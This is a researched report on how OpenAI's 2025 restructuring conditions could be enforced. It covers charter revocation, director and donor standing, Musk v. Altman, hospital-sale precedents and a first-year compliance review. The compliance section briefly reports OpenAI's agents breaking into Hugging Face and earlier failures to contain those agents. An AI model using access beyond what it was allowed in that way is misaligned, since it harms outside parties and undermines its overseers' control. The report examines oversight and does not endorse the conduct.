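Jennings has one direct power over OpenAI Group, which is to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke its charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers. Section 284 of the Delaware Code's corporation law, *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*, gives her this power over any corporation and lets the court appoint receivers and wind up the company. Under the same section, she cannot bring a claim of nonuse until a corporation is two years old, which for OpenAI Group means late October 2027, but the two-year wait does not apply to claims of abuse or misuse.

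Jennings could argue that a public benefit corporation misuses its charter when it abandons the benefit the charter names, but past cases would not help her much. In *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People*, a case about a segregationist group, the court said that judges generally look for "a sustained course of fraud, immorality or violations of statutory law" and might be reluctant to decide for themselves which activities harm the public.

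Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes charter revocation as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. Its Delaware example is Backpage.com, a site that repeatedly ran advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. Releasing a model after a hurried safety review would be much less serious than what Backpage did.

Revocation would also harm the people Jennings is supposed to protect. The Foundation's largest asset is its stake in OpenAI Group, and a forced liquidation could destroy much of the stake's value. Receivers might sell the models to a buyer with no safety committee. The power is still useful in negotiations, because section 284 lets the court make whatever orders it finds "just and equitable" about a company's affairs after revoking its charter. But OpenAI's lawyers would know that a court was unlikely to revoke the charter.

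### The Foundation's own directors

The Foundation could sue OpenAI Group for breaking their contract, but nine of its directors also sit on the company's board, and they could outvote Kolter and Christiano on whether to sue.

In California, a single director may be able to sue. Section 5142(a) of the Corporations Code lets an officer or director of a charity, or anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, sue over a breach of charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers applied this statute to OpenAI's nonprofit, so Kolter or Christiano could cite her ruling. OpenAI would probably repeat its argument that the statute does not cover a Delaware corporation, and a California state court would be free to agree.

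Delaware is less open to suits by directors. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no stock sue on a business corporation's behalf. The court might treat a charity differently, since a charity has no stockholders who could sue instead.

A dissenting director might also be removed from the board. Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* summarizes a 2014 decision about a bishop whom a charity's board had removed as a director. He argued that the removal violated the bylaws and the other directors' duties, but the Court of Chancery upheld it. The court also held that doubts about whether three of the eight directors were validly in office would not undo the vote. California gives more protection to directors who have already sued. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), its Supreme Court held that a charity director who sues and then loses her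 seat can continue the suit.

### Relators and members of the public

Section 5142(a) lets California's attorney general authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue in the state's name. The relator normally pays for the case, but the attorney general controls it and can end it.

The arrangement could let an advocacy group with money and technical experts prepare a case that the state lacked the staff to bring. But the attorney general, who negotiated the conditions with OpenAI, would have to approve the lawsuit and could settle it over the group's objections.

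Delaware has removed a similar route from section 284. The 2016 Delaware Code directed the attorney general's office to seek revocation of a charter on its own motion or "upon the relation of a proper party". The current version mentions only a motion by the attorney general. Someone who wants OpenAI Group to lose its charter can write to Jennings, but has no formal role under the statute.

Ordinary members of the public have the weakest position. They share their status as the Foundation's beneficiaries with everyone else, and courts restrict charity suits partly to protect charities from harassment. They could try to enforce the California memorandum as a contract made for their benefit. California's Supreme Court rejected a comparable claim in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), in which unemployed residents of East Los Angeles sued companies that had agreed with the federal government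 to train and hire them. The memorandum is also restricted to its two parties, which would make a claim against OpenAI even harder.

### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

The fullest test of private enforcement was a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a donor who helped found OpenAI. He gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He sued in August 2024 in federal court in the Northern District of California, more than a year before the 2025 conditions existed.

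Musk claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and be open source. He accused OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaking the trust, deceiving him and enriching themselves unjustly. He also sued Microsoft for helping them.

Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop the restructuring until the trial. She refused in March 2025 because the existence of a trust was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She indicated that the balance would favor Musk if the gifts had created a trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit.

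The agreements with the two states did not end Musk's case. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". The California memorandum includes no claim to settle anyone else's lawsuit.

#### Why the judge let a donor sue

Ten days before the memorandum's date, OpenAI (2025) asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject Musk's claims without a trial. It argued that a donor had no standing to enforce a charitable trust. Musk had given most of the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which take ownership of a gift and let the donor recommend where it goes. OpenAI also argued that this ended any legal interest he had.

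Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January 2026. She began with *Holt*, a 1964 case in which California's Supreme Court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust to sue alongside the attorney general. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over the terms of a gift for a professorship. An older edition of an influential summary of American trust law excluded donors from those who can enforce a trust, but the newer edition includes the person who creates the trust. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that California courts follow the newer edition.

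The judge held that the intermediaries made no difference because Musk had recommended the gifts to OpenAI and the funds had followed his advice. The opposite rule would leave many charitable gifts without a donor able to enforce them.

The remaining issue was the terms of Musk's gifts. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI argued that Musk had only supported its general mission. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor's condition can overlap with what a charity already intends to do, and left it to the trial to decide whether Musk had set any conditions.

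The lawsuit also uncovered evidence that outsiders would not otherwise have seen. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie".

#### Why Musk lost

The trial in Musk's case against OpenAI began on 27 April 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

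On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he had discovered the wrongdoing only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. OpenAI had evidence that he knew much earlier. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018.

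The nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the claim against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors did not rule on OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its employees.

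Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. In a post quoted by The Decoder (2026), he insisted that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal yet.

#### What it means for other private suits

The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI honored its commitments to its donors, and it does not prevent other donors from suing. The ruling on standing helps them, but it comes from a federal trial judge interpreting state law, so other courts need not follow it. On appeal, OpenAI could defend its victory by arguing that Musk never had standing.

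Another donor would still have to show that her gift was tied to safety. An early donor might claim that it was, because OpenAI's founders agreed at the outset that "safety should be a first-class requirement", but she would need evidence that she had attached that condition to her own gift. She would also have to explain why she had waited, perhaps by arguing that the October 2025 restructuring was a new breach. With a three-year limit, that argument would give her until about October 2028 to sue.

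Even a donor who won her case would be enforcing the terms of a gift, not the 2025 conditions. She might also need the state's cooperation, because section 12591 of the California Government Code bars courts from changing or ending a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case.

| Who could act | Legal basis | Possible remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | The memorandum as a contract | An order to carry out a specific promise | OpenAI Group is not a party, and the safety terms are vague |
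| California's attorney general | Charity supervision act | Sworn testimony, documents, an injunction, a receiver, small fines | The act is mainly about charitable funds |
| Delaware's attorney general | The Delaware statement | Perhaps an order to keep a commitment | No court has decided whether the statement is enforceable |
| Delaware's attorney general | Common-law authority over charities | A court order against the Foundation's directors | Courts defer to honest decisions |
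| Delaware's attorney general | Section 284 | Loss of OpenAI Group's charter | Courts expect sustained wrongdoing, and the Foundation could lose most of its wealth |
| The Foundation | Its contract with OpenAI Group | An order to obey a halt | Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
| One Foundation director | California's section 5142(a) | A court order to protect the charity's assets | The statute may not cover a Delaware nonprofit |
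| A relator | Permission to sue in California's name | The same as the state could win in a charity suit | The attorney general must agree and can end the case |
| A donor | A special interest in a gift | An order to respect the gift's terms | Proof of a condition, and time limits |
| A member of the public | Perhaps the memorandum, as an intended beneficiary | Probably none | No special interest, and the memorandum covers only its parties |

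## How have similar conditions on hospital sales been enforced?

When a charity sells a hospital to a business, the buyer may want to close departments that lose money. Attorneys general have therefore asked buyers to keep emergency rooms open, or to go on treating poor patients, for a set number of years. Disputes over the bankruptcy of Verity Health in California and HCA Healthcare's purchase of Mission Health in North Carolina show what can happen to such promises. These cases are probably not typical, because both went badly enough to reach court, and a buyer that keeps its promises leaves much less of a record.

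### California's power to refuse a sale

Sections 5914 to 5926 of the California Corporations Code require a nonprofit that runs a hospital to get the attorney general's written consent before it sells a material part of its assets to a business. The attorney general must hold a public meeting and normally has 90 days to refuse, consent, or consent with conditions. The law also covers nonprofits formed in other states, which avoids OpenAI's argument about whether California law applies to a Delaware charity.

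Under this statute, a hospital cannot lawfully complete its sale without Attorney General Bonta's consent. The statute applies only to health facilities, so he would have had to sue to stop OpenAI's restructuring if the company had rejected his terms.

The state also has stronger tools to enforce conditions after a hospital sale. Section 5919 lets the attorney general hire experts to monitor compliance and bill the buyer or seller. Under the California memorandum, by contrast, the OpenAI Foundation pays only for experts who study certain major transactions. Section 5926 entitles the state to a court order enforcing the conditions and to its legal fees for each violation. But the statute sets no fixed fine, so a hospital that breaks a condition faces few consequences unless the state sues.

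### Verity: conditions that a bankruptcy judge removed

In 2015 California approved a restructuring of the nonprofit hospital group later called Verity Health, with 21 conditions on O'Connor Hospital in San Jose and 22 on St. Louise Regional Hospital in Gilroy. Both hospitals had to maintain specified levels of emergency, intensive and cardiac care, and the conditions were supposed to bind "any and all current and future owners". The emergency services requirement was to last ten years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Bankrupt California hospital chain closes $235M sale*.

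Verity filed for bankruptcy after three years. It agreed to sell the two hospitals to Santa Clara County for $235 million, under a contract that let the county reject any sale order that kept the conditions in force. In December 2018 Judge Ernest Robles of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California approved the sale without the conditions. His *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018) relied on section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code, which in some circumstances lets a bankrupt company sell property free of other parties' interests in it.

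The state weakened its own case five days before the hearing by filing a paper stating that Attorney General Xavier Becerra "does not object to the sale". At the hearing, its lawyers called the paper "inartfully drafted" and said Becerra did object to losing the conditions. Robles held that Becerra had given up that objection because Verity and the county were entitled to rely on the filing. Robles later added that the state had no authority to review a hospital's sale to a county, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Becerra appealed, but the sale closed on 1 March 2019.

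A county government has its own reasons to keep an emergency room open, so patients may have lost little. The buyers for Verity's other four hospitals were private companies. Becerra approved a sale to the first, Strategic Global Management, in September 2019. According to Becker's Hospital Review, his conditions required St. Francis Medical Center near Los Angeles to stay open for at least ten years, and two of the other hospitals for five and six years.

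Verity argued that the conditions endangered the sale. Verity was losing about $450,000 a day, according to the bankruptcy court's *Memorandum of Decision* (2019), so everyone had a strong reason to accept the buyer's terms. Robles again allowed a sale without the conditions the buyer had not accepted, and this time Becerra waived his right to appeal. The deal still fell through, and Verity and Strategic Global Management ended up in litigation.

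Prime Healthcare then agreed to buy St. Francis for more than $350 million. Becerra set 21 conditions, and Verity challenged three of them as too burdensome, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Robles ruled against the state on 12 August 2020, but the parties settled the next day. Under Verity Health System's *Stipulation Resolving Debtors’ Emergency Motion for the Entry of an Order*, Prime would provide $9.35 million of charity care a year. It would also spend about $1.6 million a year on community services, which it could fund entirely with grants. Becerra dropped the third disputed condition and kept the power to enforce the rest under section 5926.

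The settlement also voided the 12 August ruling. Becerra never conceded that his conditions were an "interest in property" that a bankruptcy court could remove, so another attorney general could still contest the point. But the state kept most of its conditions on St. Francis only by weakening the ones the buyer disliked most.

### HCA: a promise nobody had defined

HCA bought Mission Health, the largest hospital system in North Carolina's mountains, for $1.5 billion in 2019. This deal resembles OpenAI's more closely than Verity's does, because the state's attorney general had no statute like California's. North Carolina law required only that the seller notify him and wait 30 days, or 60 if he asked for more time. He negotiated changes to the sale contract and then issued a "letter of nonobjection", much as Delaware did for OpenAI.

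HCA promised that for ten years it would "not discontinue the provision of" certain services at Mission Hospital in Asheville, including trauma and cancer care. The Dogwood Health Trust, a nonprofit, could enforce the promise. If the attorney general gave Dogwood notice and it did not act within 40 days, he could sue in its place. An independent monitor would check HCA's compliance.

Then-Attorney General Josh Stein sued HCA on 14 December 2023, alleging that understaffing had badly degraded emergency care at Mission and that the hospital no longer offered some cancer treatments. Mission's emergency patients waited 236 minutes on average, compared with 175 statewide, according to the lawsuit as reported in WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024). The county said the waits had sometimes left it with no available ambulances, but the court would not let it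 join the case.

#### What did "not discontinue" mean?

HCA argued that it had promised only not to eliminate a service completely, while the state argued that HCA had to maintain services at the level Mission provided before the sale. In the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026), Judge Julianna Earp found both readings reasonable and left the question for trial.

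The negotiators had foreseen this problem. Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted wording that would keep the hospital essentially as it was, but HCA wanted a literal list of services. Paulus gave in, writing to HCA that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal". A lawyer in the attorney general's office noticed that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain current service levels, and wrote to colleagues that this was "not what the APA [the sale contract] says". The office required other changes but did not change this clause.

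HCA now cites that email to argue that the attorney general cannot adopt a reading his own office had rejected before the sale. Courts are reluctant to let this kind of argument stop a government from using its official powers, but Earp held that HCA could make it here because the attorney general's right to enforce the sale agreement came from a contract. She did not accept the argument at this stage, partly because it was unclear whether HCA had ever heard the office's view.

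OpenAI could try something similar if California's negotiators had privately doubted that "safety and security issues" covered, say, the safety team's budget. California would be better protected if it also sued under its charity statute.

#### Numbers helped, but not enough

Doctors employed by Mission saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 and only 10 a year later. Earp still could not rule that HCA had "discontinued" first chemotherapy treatments, because the phrase was ambiguous and there was some evidence that patients could get them elsewhere in the hospital.

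The trauma promise was easier for the court to assess because it referred to an outside standard. HCA had to provide care "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program", and the American College of Surgeons publishes a manual for such programs. One of its standards allows no more than two intensive-care patients per nurse. Two nurses testified that the ratio was often three to one, while the hospital's former chief nursing officer testified that the hospital exceeded the limit less than four times a month. Earp thought a court could find even HCA's figure inconsistent with the promise.

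The drafters still did not define "generally consistent", and Earp had to work out whether "current" meant the 2014 manual or the 2022 one. She thought it meant the 2014 manual, though the differences were small for this case. The "current practice" benchmark in the California memorandum has a similar weakness, and there is no published manual to consult.

#### Who was checking?

HCA's lawyers objected to the state's investigation as well as its lawsuit. In a letter that Asheville Watchdog obtained, they called the state's demand for information "an improper use of the investigative authority" of the attorney general, because it concerned compliance with a contract. OpenAI would have more trouble making this argument, since California's power to investigate charities does not depend on a contract.

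The independent monitor's findings have been useful to both sides. When Stein sued, HCA pointed out that the monitor had confirmed its compliance in the latest review, according to WHQR's *N.C. Attorney General Josh Stein sues HCA Healthcare over alleged breach* (2023). Carolina Public Press reported that the monitor later found potential noncompliance two years in a row, which HCA denied. In its 2024 report to the state, HCA said it had kept every promise, according to Jones's *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement*. Without the monitor, that report would have been the main regular account of HCA's compliance.

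Federal inspectors had a more immediate effect. The agency that runs Medicare found patients at Mission in "immediate jeopardy" four times in five years, most recently in January 2026, according to the current attorney general, Jeff Jackson, quoted in Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson’s Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*. The agency accepted HCA's plan to correct the earlier problems well before the state's lawsuit was ready for trial. The repeated findings suggest that the improvements did not last.

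Earp's ruling of 27 July 2026 sent most of the case to trial, but the court had set no trial date when McDowell News published *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. In October HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the agreement, according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026). The ten-year promise expires in early 2029, so much of it will have passed even if the state wins. After it expires, HCA can stop a service if it lacks the qualified staff to provide it.

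### How OpenAI's conditions compare

| Feature | Hospital sales | OpenAI's 2025 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the state's power | A consent statute in California, a contract in North Carolina | A contract in California, uncertain in Delaware |
| If the nonprofit does not enforce its rights | North Carolina can sue in its place after 40 days | California would have to show that the Foundation's directors neglected their duties |
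| Outside monitor | One for HCA, and California can hire one at the companies' expense | None |
| Standard to meet | Named services, dollar amounts, a trauma manual | Mostly the judgment of directors and the safety committee |
| Fixed penalty | None in California's statute | None in the memorandum |
| Duration | Often five to ten years | In California, until both sides agree to end the memorandum |
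| Sale to a new owner | California tried to bind future owners, with mixed results | 21 days' notice, but the terms apply only to the two parties |

OpenAI's conditions are better than HCA's on duration because OpenAI cannot simply wait for the California memorandum to expire. HCA's contract allowed it to end long-term acute care at one site after two years, and it later closed the hospital there without breaking its promise, according to Asheville Watchdog's *Mission Tries to Retain Beds It Gave up*.

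If OpenAI Group went bankrupt, someone might buy its models without the corporation whose charter contains the mission-only clause. Bankruptcy law also lets a company abandon many contracts that both sides are still performing, which might include the one giving the Safety and Security Committee its approval right. California could object, but Verity's experience suggests that a judge would face great pressure to approve any sale that kept the business running.

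The comparison with hospitals is limited because a state can count chemotherapy patients but has no similar measure of whether a committee was right to release a model. Earp could also use the surgeons' manual, a standard that HCA had not written, while AI developers still largely write their own rules for releasing models. Hospital failures are easier to see from outside, too. Patients, ambulance crews and nurses could all describe conditions at Mission, but only a few employees may know that a company cut short a safety test.

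Delay also matters more for AI, because a court cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. If HCA loses at trial, it can still hire oncologists and resume treating patients, although too late for some of them.

### What a stronger agreement could include

The simplest improvement would be to copy North Carolina's right to step in. If the Foundation failed to enforce its contract with OpenAI Group, the attorney general could sue the company directly, without first proving that the Foundation's directors had done anything wrong. Forty days would be much too long for a dispute over a model's release, so the agreement might allow two days. It should also specify how the state gives notice, because HCA disputes whether North Carolina properly notified Dogwood before suing.

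An agreement could also set measurable requirements for how a safety decision is made, though not for whether the decision is right. For example, OpenAI Group might promise not to release a major model until the committee had received the safety team's full written report and recorded its reasons for approval. An outside monitor could check both documents. A determined company could satisfy the rule with a poor report, but it could no longer release a model the committee had never examined.

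The monitor would need access to employees and test results, and OpenAI Group should pay for the monitoring, as California can require hospital buyers to do. HCA's case suggests that the agreement should also specify what happens if the monitor finds noncompliance. The company could be required to correct the problem by a fixed date or pause the release until the committee had reviewed it again.

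The agreement could require any buyer of the models to sign the same terms before the deal closes, so that the terms survive a sale. That would help in an ordinary sale, but a bankruptcy judge might still override the requirement. Daily fines would also be hard to secure by contract, because courts often refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish rather than compensate. A legislature could do more by extending the hospital statute to charities that control AI companies and adding a fixed penalty, which the statute lacks.

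## Did OpenAI keep the conditions in the first year?

OpenAI's conditions have no independent monitor like the one that checked whether HCA was keeping its promises in North Carolina. Outsiders therefore have to piece together what happened in the first year from company announcements, public filings, two critical reviews and testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit.

By early December 2026, these sources showed that OpenAI had kept five of its commitments, most of them easy to keep. It appeared to be late with its first public report on the mission. Critics dispute whether it kept three others, and outsiders cannot check the rest, including most of the safety terms.

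### The two reviews

Not For Private Gain published the more detailed review, by Tyler Whitmer and four colleagues, in September 2026. The five work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and had opposed the restructuring. They want the Foundation to act as a real check on the company, with its own chief executive, staff for the Safety and Security Committee and much more disclosure.

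The review found OpenAI compliant with five of 20 commitments, "presumed compliant" with eight and "potentially noncompliant" with three. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or too early to judge, and found no definite breaches. A "presumed compliant" rating offers limited reassurance because it can be given without public evidence. For example, Not For Private Gain presumes that OpenAI's leaders are meeting the attorneys general as required, but nothing about those meetings is public.

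The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 is harsher. It comes from critics who had warned California Attorney General Bonta in May that OpenAI's board structure lacked the safeguards needed for independent oversight. They think it was never realistic to expect such closely overlapping boards to put the mission ahead of profit. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and accused it of removing safety from its mission and dismantling its safety teams.

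The verdict on safety is the weaker of the two. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from a tax form, but the Foundation's legal purpose did not change. The Report Card's summary also places the closure of four safety teams after the restructuring, but its longer account spreads the closures over roughly two years, so some probably happened before the conditions existed. No condition requires OpenAI to keep a particular team, although closing one might count as a safety issue under the mission-only clause.

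### A second director from outside the company

Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who, like Zico Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but they joined the boards of both the Foundation and the public benefit corporation. When Not For Private Gain wrote its review, OpenAI still had not met the requirement.

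On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation satisfied paragraph 14 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board but not to the public benefit corporation's. The Report Card suggests this was a public relations move, because it came during the uproar over OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, but OpenAI's motive doesn't affect whether it complied.

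Christiano's expertise matters more. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain listed five signs that would show whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. One was a new independent director qualified to oversee safety decisions, and Christiano fits that description.

Christiano has little formal power, though. He and Kolter have two of the 11 votes. The memorandum gives the right to observe OpenAI Group's board meetings to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, so Christiano's appointment alone does not give him that right. Paragraph 14 does not guarantee him a seat on the committee either. He can still question the other directors, put an objection on the record and perhaps sue under California's charity law.

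### The missing annual report

In September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group had not yet published the yearly mission report that paragraph 17 requires. Not For Private Gain expected one soon because the first anniversary of the restructuring was approaching.

The anniversary passed with no sign of the report. In early November OpenAI's *Recent news* page led with product launches, and by early December the report still did not seem to have appeared. OpenAI probably breached the condition, though it might have published the report somewhere less prominent.

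OpenAI could also argue that its report isn't late, because companies usually publish an annual report some months after the year it covers. California could reply that publishing nothing in 13 months is not reporting "at least annually". The state has the better argument, but a short delay would give it little reason to sue. If the report never appears, this would be one of the easiest breaches to prove.

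The contents will matter more than the date. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, notes that the leading AI companies all claim to "benefit humanity". A report that only described helpful products could have come from any of them. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include information that would be harder to turn into advertising, including:

- how much money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology the Safety and Security Committee has received
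- when the committee learned of safety incidents and what it did about them
- how directors who sit on both boards have handled conflicts, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers
- how OpenAI would carry out its pledge to stop competing with a safer rival that was close to building AGI

### What Kolter told the court

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers is the testimony of its chair, Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more information before its final review also delayed models. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

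This is sworn testimony that the committee has slowed releases and that OpenAI has accepted the delays. It also suggests that the committee's informal influence may matter more than its veto. If OpenAI will not release a model before the committee's final review, the committee can delay the launch by requesting more test results, without ordering a halt.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with paragraph 11, which covers the power to halt a release, based on this testimony. That rating seems generous, because Kolter said that the committee "requested" delays, whereas paragraph 11 lets it require them. OpenAI agreed each time, so nobody knows what would happen if it refused. The company may have agreed because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays the company was willing to accept.

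The quoted testimony does not give dates for the formal delays either. The written consent describing the committee's role dates from September 2024, about 20 months before Kolter testified, and the 2025 conditions had been in force for less than seven of those months. One or both delays may therefore have happened before OpenAI made any promise to the states.

Outsiders also do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A two-day wait for a missing document would be very different from a two-month wait because a model could help someone attack a power grid. Outsiders do not know how many releases the committee approved without delay either, so they cannot judge whether two delays were a lot.

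OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The committee can only halt what it knows about, and according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the company's agents.

OpenAI's published safety policy doesn't fill these gaps. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although the company promises in that document to review it at least once a year. The framework therefore does not mention the split into two organizations or the committee's power to stop a model that has passed the company's own risk thresholds.

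OpenAI had also planned to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level of capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The announcement described stronger safeguards, and OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising safeguards it should already have written down. This objection concerns how OpenAI follows its own policy and does not show a breach of the 2025 conditions.

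### Who works for the committee?

The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who would lead grants for AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, who would lead grants for life sciences. By September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

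Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the Musk trial that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". The OpenAI Foundation's website similarly describes the Foundation as advancing its mission through three programs.

Taylor had a point about research, since the people who build the models are best placed to run most of the tests. But the Foundation is supposed to check the company's decisions, so it needs people who can tell whether a test was any good.

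The Foundation can afford to hire expert reviewers. Its latest tax filing valued its OpenAI shares and rights to shares at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten reviewers at $1 million each would cost at most 1% of that planned spending.

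Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13, which requires the company to give the Foundation the people and services it reasonably needs. A violation would be hard to prove because the Foundation's own board decides what is reasonable. If the board never asked for reviewers, OpenAI Group could say that it had refused nothing. The state would then have to argue that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty to the mission.

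The Report Card overstates the memorandum's terms when it says they require the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The memorandum sets no staffing level.

### Are most of the directors independent?

Sam Altman is the only OpenAI Group director who works for the company. If employment were the only test, OpenAI would easily have the independent majority that paragraph 15 requires. But outside interests count too, and Not For Private Gain listed business ties for six of the nine people on both boards:

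| Director | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
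| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

On the strictest view, only three of the nine directors are independent. To reach a majority, the board has to count at least two of the others as independent. That may be reasonable for some of them. A bank that buys a few AI services probably doesn't depend on OpenAI's profits, but a company that builds its main product on OpenAI's models might. OpenAI has not explained which directors it counts as independent or how it decided.

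The *OpenAI Report Card* describes a more direct conflict of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that was in talks to sell power to OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

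D'Angelo's shares matter most for the safety conditions, because he was one of the Safety and Security Committee's four members in November 2025. Cerebras, as a supplier, may sell more chips if OpenAI trains and releases models faster. The mission-only clause in the memorandum (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" in safety decisions. D'Angelo would therefore have to ignore his Cerebras shares as well as OpenAI's share price. Nothing in the public record shows that he failed to do so.

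Not For Private Gain rated the commitment to an independent majority "potentially noncompliant", and it is fair to call compliance "disputed". Paragraph 15 lets OpenAI Group's board decide whether its members are independent, so a challenger would probably have to show that the board decided dishonestly or unreasonably. No court has considered how much deference the board should get.

### Protection for teenagers

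OpenAI can cite ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched in August 2026, as a new measure under paragraph 12. OpenAI released its parental controls a month before the memorandum, so they are better evidence of what it was already doing.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and Not For Private Gain cited that lawsuit and experts' doubts when it rated the company "partially compliant". An investigation by 42 attorneys general, which Stan reported the same month, also covered child protection. These complaints are about whether OpenAI has done enough, but paragraph 12 does not set that standard.

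### The record in December 2026

The table covers the 20 commitments that Not For Private Gain rated, updated to reflect Christiano's appointment and the passing of the anniversary. The numbers come from the California memorandum.

| Result | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Shown to be met | Headquarters in California (1), the Foundation's Class N shares (2), the same mission for both organizations (3), publication of the OpenAI Charter (4), a second Foundation-only director (14) |
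| Shown to be missed | None for certain, but the yearly public report (17) appears overdue |
| Disputed | Measures for teenagers (12), resources for the Foundation (13), a majority of independent directors (15) |
| Impossible to check from outside | Directors' loyalty to the mission (5), charitable assets in California (6), the Foundation's approval of major changes (7), considering only the mission on safety (8), the committee's approval right (9), its chair's access to information (10), its power to halt a release (11), conflict policies and independent committees (16), meetings with the states (18), notice of major changes (19), training for directors (21) |

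Some of the conditions in the last row have probably caused no trouble. For example, Not For Private Gain knew of no event that required the Foundation's approval or 21 days' notice to California. OpenAI's planned stock market listing could be the first test of both requirements.

The safety conditions are in that row because they concern what directors knew and why they acted. Anyone can compare two lists of directors or read a charter filed in Delaware, but the public can't tell from a model's launch whether the committee studied it carefully for a month or approved it after ten minutes.

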